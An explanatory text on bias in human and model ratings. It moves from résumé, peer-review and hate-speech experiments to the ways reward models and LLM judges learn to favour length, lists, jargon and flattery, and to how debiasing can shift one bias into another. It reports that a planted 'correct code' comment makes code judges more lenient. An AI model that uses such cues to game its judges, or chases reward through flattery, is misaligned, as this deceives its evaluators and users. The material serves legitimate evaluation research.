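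One of the 18 traits was height. Whenever a group of students gave speakers significantly different heights in English and Canadian French, they judged them taller in English. This is the clearest error in the study, because a speaker's height is the same in both languages. A difference in self-confidence ratings is harder to call an error, since people may really be more confident in one of their languages. A speaker's pitch or pace might also change with the language. Preston tried to prevent this by choosing people who regularly used both languages, but had to assume that it worked.

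Most matched-guise studies hide from listeners that they are hearing the same person twice. In *On matching speaker (dis)guises*, Soukup questions whether this is necessary. She once tried out an experiment in Oman on a man whose aunt had made the recordings. He recognised her in both languages, yet rated her as much less educated when she spoke Baluchi, a minority language, than when she spoke Arabic. A single case can't show how listeners behave in general, but it does show that a rater can notice the edit and still respond to it.

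### The same résumé under two names

Economists used to study hiring by sending pairs of actors, one White and one from a minority, to apply for the same jobs. Even carefully matched actors differed in other ways, and they knew what the study was about. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, avoided both problems by sending only résumés and choosing the names on them at random.

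The researchers answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements for sales, clerical, administrative and customer-service jobs in Boston and Chicago. Most employers received four résumés, two stronger and two weaker. In each pair, one résumé had a name common among White Americans and rare among African Americans, such as Emily Walsh, and the other had a name with the opposite pattern, such as Lakisha Washington. The researchers found these names in birth records, then asked people in public places in Chicago what race they associated with each. They dropped names that people did not associate with the intended race, including Maurice and Jerome.

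Of the 4,870 résumés, those with White names received interview callbacks 9.65% of the time and those with African-American names 6.45% of the time. The difference was about as large as the effect of eight extra years of experience.

The bias is much harder to see in single employers. Most (83%) called nobody, about 5% called equal numbers from the two groups, 8.4% favoured the White names and 3.5% favoured the African-American names. A single case proves little, because an employer who calls Emily and not Lakisha may have preferred Emily's résumé, which differed from Lakisha's. The evidence comes from the imbalance between the 111 employers who favoured White names and the 46 who favoured African-American names.

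### Whether the name signals class

People infer more than race from names. Social class is the most obvious candidate, and the sociologist S. Michael Gaddis is among those who have studied these inferences. An employer who reads "Latoya" may imagine a poor family and react to that. The two names being compared may therefore not be information equivalent, in the sense used earlier for survey experiments.

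Bertrand and Mullainathan tested this explanation with Massachusetts birth records, which show the share of mothers who had finished high school for each baby name. If employers were reacting to class, names from more educated families should have received more callbacks than other names of the same race and sex, but the correlation between callbacks and mothers' education was slightly or moderately negative in all four combinations of race and sex. For example, 74% of Jamals' mothers had finished high school, compared with 53% of Leroys', but Jamal received callbacks 6.6% of the time and Leroy 9.4%.

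None of these correlations was statistically significant, and each rests on only eight or nine names. Employers also don't see birth records, so the class they imagine may differ from the actual one. The results make it less likely that class explains the whole gap, but it may still explain part of it. A better test would vary class separately from race, for instance by using several names for each race that people associate with different class backgrounds.

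Bertrand and Mullainathan's second argument uses the applicants' addresses, which they assigned at random. An address in a wealthier or more educated neighbourhood raised callbacks. If African-American names mainly suggested poverty, a good address should have corrected that impression and so helped those applicants more than applicants with White names, but it did not.

### When groups seem to vary by different amounts

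The economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman raised another objection. Employers do not learn everything about an applicant from a résumé, and they may believe that what they can't see varies more in one group than in another. This belief can create a gap in callbacks even if employers think equally well of both groups on average.

Suppose an employer wants people who would score above 70 on a scale of suitability. A résumé suggests a score of 60, whatever the name on it, but the employer thinks that actual scores vary more around this figure in group A (a standard deviation of 10) than in group B (a standard deviation of 5). The applicant then has a 16% chance of scoring above 70 if they belong to group A, but only a 2% chance if they belong to group B. With a stronger résumé that suggests a score of 80, the chances are 84% and 98%, so group B has the advantage. The researcher's choice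 of résumé can therefore decide which group appears to suffer discrimination. It can also hide a real dislike of one group if the difference in variation offsets that dislike.

The economist David Neumark devised a correction that uses differences in the applicants' qualifications. In a simple version, the probability that an applicant from group $g$ with qualifications $q$ gets a callback is

$$P(\text{callback}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\beta q + \mu_g - c}{\sigma_g}\right).$$

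Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $\beta$ is the value of a qualification, $\mu_g$ is how favourably employers regard the group on average, $c$ is the bar, and $\sigma_g$ is how much they think the group varies. One more unit of qualification raises the term in brackets by $\beta/\sigma_g$. If $\beta$ is the same for both groups, the researcher can use the ratio of these increases to find the ratio of the two $\sigma$ values, and then estimate the difference in $\mu_g$.

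In their résumé experiment, Bertrand and Mullainathan used a third of their data to estimate which features attract callbacks, then divided the remaining résumés into a weaker and a stronger half.

| Résumés | White names | African-American names |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker half | 7.18% | 5.37% |
| Stronger half | 13.60% | 8.60% |

By the formula, the better résumés raised the term in brackets by about 0.36 for White names and 0.24 for African-American names. Taken at face value, this means employers thought applicants with African-American names varied about 1.5 times as much as applicants with White names. The low callback rates imply that most résumés fell well short of the bar, so greater variation should have helped applicants with African-American names, as it helped group A with the weaker résumé. Applicants with African-American names still received fewer callbacks, so the correction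 would increase their estimated disadvantage.

This calculation is rough, and the difference between 0.36 and 0.24 could be due to chance. The correction also fails if employers give less credit for the same qualification when the name is African-American, perhaps because they stop reading sooner. That would produce the same pattern in the table without any difference in variation.

In any case, the objection is about why employers treat the names differently, not whether they do. Bertrand and Mullainathan point out that an employer who uses race as a factor in reviewing résumés meets the legal definition of discrimination, whatever the motive. For ratings of texts, the problem is smaller if raters can see everything they have to judge. It may still arise when they turn a vague impression into a yes or no, so a tester should include items that clearly differ in quality and, where possible,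 collect scores on a scale with more points.

### Whether race can change by itself

The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann raises a deeper objection to these experiments, which is that race is a social category made up partly of the status, history and expectations that people attach to it. If a researcher could strip all of these away as confounders, it isn't clear that what remained would still be race. Yet the experiments seem to assume that a researcher can switch race as they would font size, leaving everything else about a person the same. On her view, no experiment can isolate "the effect of race alone", however good the matching.

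This objection applies to the class problem too. A researcher who finds names that suggest the same class for both races has removed one thing that employers associate with race. This makes the test fairer only if the association is a confounder rather than part of the discrimination, and the researcher can't tell which it is from the callbacks.

One reply is to make a narrower claim. Bertrand and Mullainathan note that their effects are, technically, about how racially distinctive a name sounds. They can say that changing the names changed the callbacks without relying on a theory of race. To call the result a bias, though, they also need the premise that applicants with the same qualifications deserve the same response whatever their names, which is a judgement about fairness and the purpose of hiring. A tester who edits the name on an essay needs the same kind of premise, and it is usually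 easy to defend if the target question is whether the essay's argument is valid.

### One manuscript by a laureate and a newcomer

Raters can also tell from a name how successful the author has been. Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Nobel and novice* with a finance paper by two of their own team. One, Vernon Smith, had won the Nobel Memorial Prize in Economic Sciences and had about 54,000 citations, while the other, Sabiou Inoua, was an early-career researcher with 42. Both worked at the same institute, so the manuscript could truthfully list either man as corresponding author.

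The editor of the *Journal of Behavioral and Experimental Finance* invited 3,299 researchers to review the paper, and 534 submitted reports. They had agreed to take part in a study but did not know its design. In the three main conditions, the invitation named no author. The manuscript listed Inoua, Smith or no author, depending on the condition.

| Name on the manuscript | Reports | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision |
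|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 101 | 65.4% | 9.9% |
| None | 110 | 48.2% | 23.6% |
| Smith | 102 | 22.6% | 58.8% |

The rejection rate was 43 percentage points lower with Smith's name than with Inoua's. Compared with the anonymous version, Smith's name helped and Inoua's name hurt. The anonymous reviews weren't necessarily the accurate ones, though. Reviewers who saw Inoua's name may have looked harder and found real faults, which could make the harshest reviews the most accurate.

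The review form asked whether the data supported the conclusions. Roughly 20% of reviewers agreed that they did when they saw Inoua's name, 35% when they saw no name and 60% when they saw Smith's. A distinguished author's past work is some evidence about a new paper, but it is a weak justification for these differences, because the answer depends on what is in the manuscript, which all the reviewers had. An editor also knows who wrote a paper, and asks reviewers for an independent assessment. If reviewers raise their scores because of the name and the editor then considers the name again, the name counts twice.

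Huber and colleagues think that reviewers assumed a Nobel laureate's paper would be good. This is an example of the *halo effect*, in which one favourable fact influences the judgement of everything else. They consider friendship and flattery unlikely explanations, because few reviewers would have known Smith personally and all the reports were anonymous. But reviewers may also have inferred different national or ethnic origins from the two names, and the experiment can't separate this effect from that of fame. Using pairs of famous and unknown authors with similar names would help separate them.

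The experiment used one manuscript, so its 313 main reports measure the effect precisely for that paper but provide little evidence about others. Fame might matter less for a paper whose quality is obvious, but this paper's anonymous reviewers split almost evenly on whether to reject it.

In two further conditions, the invitation itself named Smith or Inoua. Of the researchers who replied, 38.5% accepted when the invitation named Smith, 30.7% when it named nobody and 28.5% when it named Inoua. Reviewers who knew Inoua's name when they accepted were milder than those who learned it later, and with them his disadvantage compared with fully anonymous review was no longer statistically significant. A tester who lets raters choose items after seeing the names would therefore underestimate the bias, because some of the harshest raters would decline.

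Journals and conferences can't easily supply the missing variety of papers, because they don't usually assign names at random. *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* examined 21,535 articles at 71 computer-science conferences and found that newcomers to a conference were underrepresented where reviewers could see the authors' names. The analysis allowed for each conference's size, age and reputation, but conferences choose their own rules, and those that hide names may differ in other ways. *Nudging science towards fairer evaluations* studied 156,015 submissions to physics journals that encouraged authors to hide their names but left the choice to them, and found that more prominent first authors were less likely to hide theirs. Reviewers who learn this pattern could take a missing name as a sign that the author is less well known.

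Researchers could test the effect of authorship labels in the same way, by showing raters the same text attributed to a person, attributed to an AI system, or unlabeled. The label should not affect ratings of a proof's validity, but it may properly affect ratings of a condolence letter's sincerity. It can also change how closely people read, as Inoua's name may have done.

### Tweets with information about the speaker

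In all these experiments, the tester could argue that the author's identity should not affect the rating. Offensive language is a harder case, because the same word can be an insult from an outsider and a friendly greeting within a group. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) examines how people label tweets in African American English (AAE), a dialect common among African Americans, though many don't use it and some other people do.

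They began with two existing collections of labelled tweets. A program estimated how likely each tweet was to be in AAE, and this estimate correlated with the label "offensive" in one collection (0.42) and "abusive" in the other (0.35). To interpret such correlations as bias, they assumed that the average tweet is not inherently more toxic in one dialect than in another. They acknowledged that testing this assumption would require a deep understanding of the social norms around profanity.

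The assumption is reasonable for tweets in general, but the collections were not random samples. The first came from searching Twitter for terms from a database of hate speech. Such a search will find harmless tweets containing reclaimed slurs as well as real abuse, and the mixture may differ between dialects, so an experiment was needed.

Sap and colleagues selected 1,351 tweets from the two collections and obtained five ratings of each tweet in each of three conditions:

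- **Control.** Workers saw only the tweet.
- **Dialect.** Workers also saw the program's estimate of the tweet's dialect, with instructions to treat dialect as a sign of the author's race.
- **Race.** Workers were told the author's likely race, which the program had inferred from the dialect.

The workers said whether each tweet was offensive to them, and whether it could be offensive to anyone. The table shows their answers for the AAE tweets. The average counts "no" as 0, "maybe" as 0.5 and "yes" as 1.

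| Question | Condition | No | Maybe | Yes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive to anyone? | Control | 32.3% | 25.1% | 42.5% | 0.55 |
| Offensive to anyone? | Dialect | 44.1% | 22.7% | 33.1% | 0.44 |
| Offensive to anyone? | Race | 41.4% | 28.4% | 30.1% | 0.44 |
| Offensive to you? | Control | 60.6% | 12.5% | 26.9% | 0.33 |
| Offensive to you? | Dialect | 64.0% | 12.8% | 23.2% | 0.30 |
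| Offensive to you? | Race | 67.0% | 15.0% | 18.0% | 0.25 |

Both kinds of information lowered the average for "offensive to anyone" by 0.11. For "offensive to you", only the fall in the race condition was statistically significant.

Each condition used different workers: 110 in the control, 143 with dialect information and 81 with race information. Sap and colleagues don't say they assigned workers at random, so the groups may have differed from the start. Each worker also gave dozens of ratings, about 61 on average in the control condition, so the results contain less independent evidence than if every rating had come from a different worker. Two separate groups arrived at 0.44, which makes a chance result less likely but doesn't rule it out.

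### Why this is not an ordinary invariance test

The tweets had the same wording in every condition, so the experiment would be an invariance test if the speaker's identity didn't affect the correct label. But workers were told about the speaker because identity does affect the label, so the item to be rated is arguably the tweet together with its speaker. If so, the fall from 0.55 to 0.44 may be a correct response to new information.

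A test of dialect itself would change the dialect of the tweet and keep the speaker the same. Sap and colleagues give examples of such rewrites, though they scored them with Perspective, a program for detecting toxic comments, and not with human raters. Perspective gave "I saw his ass yesterday" a toxicity score of 95% and "I saw him yesterday" a score of 6%. In AAE, the first sentence is an ordinary way of saying the second. If the target question is whether the speaker insulted anyone, both sentences should get the same label, and the program has made an error.

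Even this rewrite needs to be justified, because it removes a word that many people outside the dialect consider vulgar. If the question is whether a sentence could offend *anyone*, the first version plausibly could. Whether the word should affect the rating therefore depends on whose reaction counts. AAE speakers can best judge whether two versions mean the same thing, and a tester should ask them before showing either version to the raters.

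The second question is whether a tweet offends the worker. The answer is a personal reaction, so a change in the answers is not by itself evidence of error.

### What the lower ratings could mean

Sap and colleagues interpret the result as a reduction in bias. In their view, workers unfamiliar with AAE mistook its ordinary vocabulary for abuse, and the information corrected them. This is plausible, since about three quarters of the workers described themselves as White and the control group had no hint that a dialect was involved.

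But the workers may also have wanted to avoid appearing prejudiced, a possibility Sap and colleagues mention. A worker who sees "A Twitter user that is likely Black/African American tweeted" can guess what the study is about and may hesitate to call the tweet offensive. Ratings would then fall even for offensive tweets, and the new labels could be less accurate than the old ones.

A third possible explanation is that some workers may have applied a rule from the instructions. In both informed conditions, workers were told that certain words are usually less toxic when a minority uses them, and were given examples described as harmless in AAE or from Black speakers. Applying this rule is a good outcome if the rule is right, but it doesn't show that knowing the dialect changed how workers understood the tweets.

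The information about the speaker was also a guess. In another dataset, where Twitter users had reported their own race, the program's estimate of AAE correlated only weakly with being African American (0.21). A non-Black user may write a tweet that contains a reclaimed slur and that the program classifies as AAE. Workers would then be told that the author is probably Black, and would excuse the slur even though it is offensive coming from that author.

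Further ratings could separate these explanations. If workers are correcting a misunderstanding of the dialect, information about the speaker should lower their ratings of harmless AAE tweets but not of clear threats or insults by the same authors. If they are trying not to appear prejudiced, it should lower both. A version that names the dialect without listing harmless words would show how much of the effect came from the rule. Researchers could also ask AAE speakers to rate the tweets with no added information. An average close to 0.44 would be evidence that the control group had misread the tweets, although AAE speakers may disagree with one another about what is offensive.

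## Biases passed on to models and attempts to remove them

Companies often collect ratings to train a model on them. For chatbots this is usually a *reward model*, which learns from people's choices between pairs of answers and then scores new answers. Developers train the chatbot to write answers that get high scores. If people tended to choose answers with some feature, such as a numbered list, the reward model can rely on that feature much more than people did.

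### How a weak cue becomes a strong one

A reward model gives each answer a score $s$. The usual training method assumes that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 with probability

$$P(1 \text{ preferred to } 2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_1 - s_2)}}.$$

Suppose that two answers differ only in that one has a list, and that people choose the one with the list 65.5% of the time. The best-fitting reward model adds ln(0.655/0.345), or about 0.64 points, for the list. This describes people's choices correctly, but a developer who always picks the higher-scoring answer will get the list every time.

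Training a chatbot on the scores can have the same effect. Developers usually penalise the chatbot for departing from its original behaviour, with a strength set by a number $\beta$. If the training worked perfectly, the chatbot would produce answer $y$ with a probability proportional to $\pi_0(y)\,e^{s(y)/\beta}$, where $\pi_0(y)$ is the answer's original probability and $s(y)$ is its score. If a chatbot originally used lists half the time, the 0.64 points would raise that to 65.5% with $\beta = 1$. With $\beta = 0.1$, they would multiply the odds of a list by about 600, so the chatbot would use one almost every time.

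*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) found the figure of 65.5% in a sample of 2,500 pairs from a dataset used to train several popular reward models. The figure for technical jargon was 54.4%.

A reward model can learn a bias that the raters didn't have. If experts write better answers and also use more jargon, raters who care only about quality will still choose answers with jargon more often. The reward model is trained on the raters' choices but not their reasons, so it may reward the jargon itself.

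### Five features of chatbot answers

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested reward models on five features: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, they had GPT-4o rewrite answers to 100 questions with RATE, a double-rewriting method, to produce pairs of answers that differed mainly in that feature. For flattery, they used questions that express an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?"

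Three people judged each pair, and their majority vote became the human preference. Crowd workers judged the pairs for four of the features. Three of the researchers judged the pairs for vagueness, which used questions about language technology.

Four reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases on average. Across the edited pairs, people mildly disliked the features on the whole (an average correlation of −0.12 between having more of a feature and being chosen), while a strong reward model favoured them (+0.36). For example, reward models chose the longer version 60.1% of the time, and people chose it 33.7%.

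Three language models acting as judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose the flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. The reward models chose it slightly less often than people did.

### How far the human majority can serve as the standard

The 39.4% reflects more than bias. On flattery, the reward models and people chose the flattering answer at similar rates, but they still disagreed in 40.6% of cases, mostly because they chose it in different pairs. Two raters who each picked the flattering answer half the time at random would disagree in 50% of cases.

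The human majority was also unstable. Bharadwaj and colleagues measured agreement by counting a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as 2/3. Three people tossing coins would average 75%, or slightly less if some declared ties. Agreement was 71.9% for length and 74.1% for flattery, so three different people would often have reached a different verdict on the same pair. A second panel would have shown how much of the disagreement was noise. Agreement was highest for vagueness, at 85.7%, but those raters knew what the experiment was testing.

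Comparing how often people and models choose the edited version is more informative, because random disagreements tend to cancel out. The comparison is still flawed, because a reward model always picks the answer it scores higher, which exaggerates even a slight preference. That can't explain the result for length, since exaggerating people's preference would have made the reward models choose the *shorter* answer more often.

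The right standard also depends on whether the feature affects the quality being judged. Flattery does not make an answer more or less accurate, so an unbiased judge of accuracy would choose the flattering version about half the time, whatever people preferred. But needless jargon makes an answer less useful to an ordinary reader, so a judge of usefulness to that reader would be wrong to choose the version with more jargon about half the time. The reward models chose it 47.5% of the time, while people chose it only 20.9% of the time.

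Judging reward models against human preferences can miss biases that both share. Reward models chose the more structured version 89.5% of the time, about as often as people did, and their choices differed from people's in only 12.6% of cases. As with GPT-4o's preference for markdown, this match could reflect either a real advantage of lists or a shared bias.

### Whether model judges can check human raters

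A company might look for biases in its human raters by comparing their ratings with those of several model judges. This would work best if the models made different mistakes from people and from one another.

The evidence on models' mistakes is discouraging. Kohli's nine judges, which had about two effective votes on the original set of sentence pairs, had 2.35 and 2.48 on two further sets. When all nine agreed on the original set, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. Human annotators had between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes, though these figures may be too high because Kohli took the human majority as correct.

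More accurate models don't necessarily make more independent mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers with reference labels. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so the three together provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Ten judges built from five smaller models were right 63% of the time on average, and their errors had a correlation of 0.18.

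Some of the errors the judges share may actually be errors in the reference labels. If 4% of the labels were wrong, and each judge also made independent mistakes on 4% of the pairs, each judge would appear to be right about 92% of the time, and the judges' apparent errors would have a correlation of about 0.46. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly flipping up to 10% of the labels hardly changed the correlation for the ten weaker judges, but those judges make so many mistakes that a few wrong labels affect their correlation much less than they would for stronger judges. This makes the high correlation among the strongest models harder to interpret.

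Researchers also disagree about whether using models from different companies helps. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors correlated more between models from the same company. Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference among the strongest models, with a correlation of 0.42 between models from different companies and 0.40 between Google's Gemini models. Using several copies of one model helps even less. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), using five copies of a small model instead of one raised accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

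Models can share biases as well as errors. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026) asked models whether computer programs did what a task required. The programs came from a contest that had already established which were correct. The researchers then edited the programs without changing their behaviour, for example by adding the comment "correct code" at the top. The table shows how often four models accepted Python programs with and without this comment.

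| Judge | Correct program | Correct, with comment | Incorrect program | Incorrect, with comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.7% | 92.2% | 36.9% | 49.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 79.7% | 88.1% | 36.5% | 48.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.2% | 82.8% | 19.3% | 34.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 49.0% | 83.3% | 16.5% | 41.9% |

All four became more lenient, so a majority vote would not have removed the bias. These models are now old, but newer benchmarks still show similar problems. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) introduced JudgeBiasBench, which covers twelve biases, and found that most of the judges it tested, including strong ones, were susceptible.

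Some biases differ between models and people. Moon and colleagues found that replacing variable names with 24 random letters usually made model judges more lenient, although people tend to find such code harder to read. Some model judges in the *EMBER* test rated hedged answers less favorably, but hedging had no clear effect on people's accuracy.

A disagreement between people and models is therefore worth investigating, but agreement is weak evidence that either is right, especially if the models learned from human preferences. A model is a more independent check when it has evidence the raters lacked, for instance because it ran the program or looked up the date.

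### A scoring system that ignored most irrelevant features

Training a model on human scores doesn't always give it a bias toward longer answers. Walsh and Ivan built a system to score students' answers, using 26,571 answers that trained people had rated. When they added a sentence naming the skill being tested, the average score barely changed (3.11 to 3.09 on a scale of 1 to 5). Restating the scenario made answers 77% longer, but the average only moved to 3.12. In an earlier study of a different kind of automated system, duplicating an essay raised its score by 0.93 points on a scale of 1 to 6.

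The design may explain the difference. A language model first checks an answer for specific features of a good answer, such as suggesting a way to resolve a conflict. A simpler statistical model then combines these features into a score, using weights based on the human ratings. If length is not one of the features, the statistical model can't reward it directly.

Writing style had some effect on the system's ratings. The average rose from 2.89 for answers rewritten at a US third-grade level to 3.22 for those rewritten at about first-year college level. The simplest versions were also shorter (42 words instead of 54), so they may have lost some content. Spelling errors had little effect until they altered about 35% of the characters. At 50%, the text was close to random letters and the average fell to 1.70.

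Walsh and Ivan also matched answers with the wrong questions, a change that *should* lower the scores. The average fell to 1.69 when the new question tested a different skill, so the scores depended at least partly on what students wrote.

They suggest that such systems may have an advantage over people, because an earlier study found that spelling errors had large effects on human raters' scores. But they didn't show their edited answers to human raters, so they can't compare the two directly. They also tested only one system, and both authors work for the company that runs the assessment.

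### Hiding the feature or changing the instructions

The most direct correction is to hide the feature from raters. A journal can remove authors' names from manuscripts, and a company can convert every answer to plain text before people rate it, though raters may still guess the hidden feature from what remains. This works best for features that can be separated from the text. Hiding an answer's tone, for example, would require rewriting the answer, which would also change other features. A reward model trained only on ratings of plain text has also learned nothing about how people judge formatted answers, so developers would need to test it again before using it to score them.

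Researchers can also leave the feature visible and try to change how raters use it by changing the instructions, as Sap and colleagues did when they told workers about a tweet's dialect. Moon and colleagues asked Gemini 2.0 Flash to write test cases for each program before judging it. The average effect of their edits on accuracy fell from 5.2 to 4.2 percentage points for correct programs and from 8.4 to 4.1 for incorrect ones. However, the new instructions also made the judge stricter. It accepted 63.8% of the unedited correct programs, down from 79.7%, and its overall accuracy on unedited programs fell from about 72% to 67%.

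### Adjusting the scores

Instead of changing how raters judge, an analyst can estimate how much a feature adds to the scores and subtract it. If each extra 100 words adds $g$ points, the corrected score is

$$s' = s - g \times \frac{\text{words}}{100}.$$

Choosing $g$ is difficult. Suppose that questions needing detailed answers also tend to get higher-scoring answers. Scores rise by 0.4 points per 100 words over all the answers, but by only 0.1 among answers to the same question. Subtracting 0.4 points per 100 words removes the overall link between length and score, but it also makes the longer of two answers to the same question lose 0.3 points per 100 extra words.

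Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, found this kind of failure in a published correction that subtracts a smooth curve fitted to scores and lengths. They applied it to five reward models. On one set of general questions, the average size of the correlation between length and score fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same question, four of the five models now favoured shorter answers, and for three of these the link with length was stronger than before. On a set of school mathematics problems, all five favoured longer answers after the correction, four of them more strongly than before. When the researchers used the corrected scores to pick the best of several solutions, accuracy dropped by 3.6 percentage points for one model.

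A correction does particular harm where longer answers deserve their higher scores, as in the collection of summaries that Xu and colleagues used.

A related method changes the reward model itself. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, edit only its last step, which multiplies a list of internal numbers $h$ by weights $w$ to produce the score. They find a direction $C$ in which the internal numbers vary with a feature such as length, then reduce the weight on that direction:

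$$w' = w - \lambda\,\frac{w \cdot C}{C \cdot C}\,C.$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the score no longer changes when the internal numbers move along $C$. The method uses only the answers and their original scores to choose which features to correct for each new dataset. On JudgeBiasBench, it raised the average accuracy of five reward models from 67.0% to 73.9%. On pairs where style conflicts with people's choices, accuracy rose from 32.8% to 50.8%, which is still only about chance.

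Liu and colleagues also trained chatbots with one of the reward models. Training with the original reward model increased the average length of a small chatbot's answers from 274 words to 331, while training with the corrected one increased it only to 285. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 5, rated the answers from the chatbot trained with the corrected model as better and less flattering. This is encouraging, but Claude may share some of the biases the correction was meant to remove.

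### Training on edited pairs

An invariance test produces pairs of answers that developers can also use for training. Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for pairs in the training data in which neither answer had a given feature. They had GPT-4o add the feature to the answer people had rejected, then trained the reward model to prefer the other answer. This training cut the average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average gap between how often people and reward models chose the edited version fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Accuracy on a general test of reward models stayed about the same.

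The averages hide large differences between features. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

| Feature | Change in how often models chose the edited version | Change in disagreement with people (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Flattery | −7.9 | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
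| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |

Only vagueness and jargon clearly improved. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the rises for flattery and structure to overcorrection, because the reward models had not favoured these features more than people did. For structure, the rise could also mean that the correction reduced a bias people share, which counts as worse when human preferences are the standard.

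The training pairs encourage overcorrection. The added feature always appears in the losing answer, so the reward model learns to penalize it. To train the model to ignore the feature, developers could add it to winning and losing answers equally often, or to both answers in each pair.

This kind of training can also fail on other reward models. Liu and colleagues retrained their five models on edited pairs to compare the results with those of their own method. Average accuracy rose by 2.0 to 4.2 percentage points on their three tests, less than with that method, and one model became less accurate on two of the tests.

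### When removing one bias strengthens another

A correction can reduce the bias it targets and still make the chatbot worse. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small chatbot, Llama-3.2-3B, with a reward model whose scores they lowered in proportion to each answer's length. They trained it four times at each of three penalty strengths, including zero.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
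| Average length (tokens, roughly word fragments) | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right answers from wrong (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty made answers shorter, as intended, but also more confident and less accurate. Training without it did not change either confidence or accuracy. Even with the penalty, accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the problem.

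Lamparth and colleagues call this *reward bias substitution*. Their explanation is that when a chatbot can no longer gain points through length, training pushes it towards other features that reward models score highly, such as confidence. Part of the result may have a simpler explanation, since hedges take up words and dropping them is an easy way to shorten an answer. The rise in confidence was also small compared with the fall in accuracy. The wrong answers may have come from leaving out useful reasoning, and the experiment doesn't show that overconfidence caused them.

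Length is also linked to flattery. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses by eight models to Reddit posts by people who other users said had behaved badly. Responses that took the poster's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the model and the prompt. Penalising length could therefore favour flattery, although flattery didn't change significantly in the training experiment.

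Testing the corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers can't rule out such side effects. Lamparth and colleagues prove that this holds even if the developers know the real quality of every answer in the set. Their proof describes four chatbots with different habits, all trained with the same corrected reward model. Every test on the fixed answers gives the same result in all four cases, but one chatbot simply improves, another improves but picks up a new bias, a third exchanges one bias for another, and the fourth gets worse without picking up a new bias. The outcome depends on which high-scoring answers each chatbot tends to find, and the fixed set may contain few such answers.

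Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published correction methods and found none whose reported results were enough to show that it had removed a bias without side effects. For twelve of the methods, the results showed that the trained model improved, but didn't include the effects on a stated list of other features.

After any correction, developers should therefore repeat the invariance test on several features, including ones they did not try to correct. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and flattery, and trying the corrected reward model with at least two different chatbots. The test items should include answers that those chatbots write after training. For the history chatbot, developers would edit the length, tone and layout of its new answers, then change some dates to check that the reward model still lowers the score when an answer becomes wrong.
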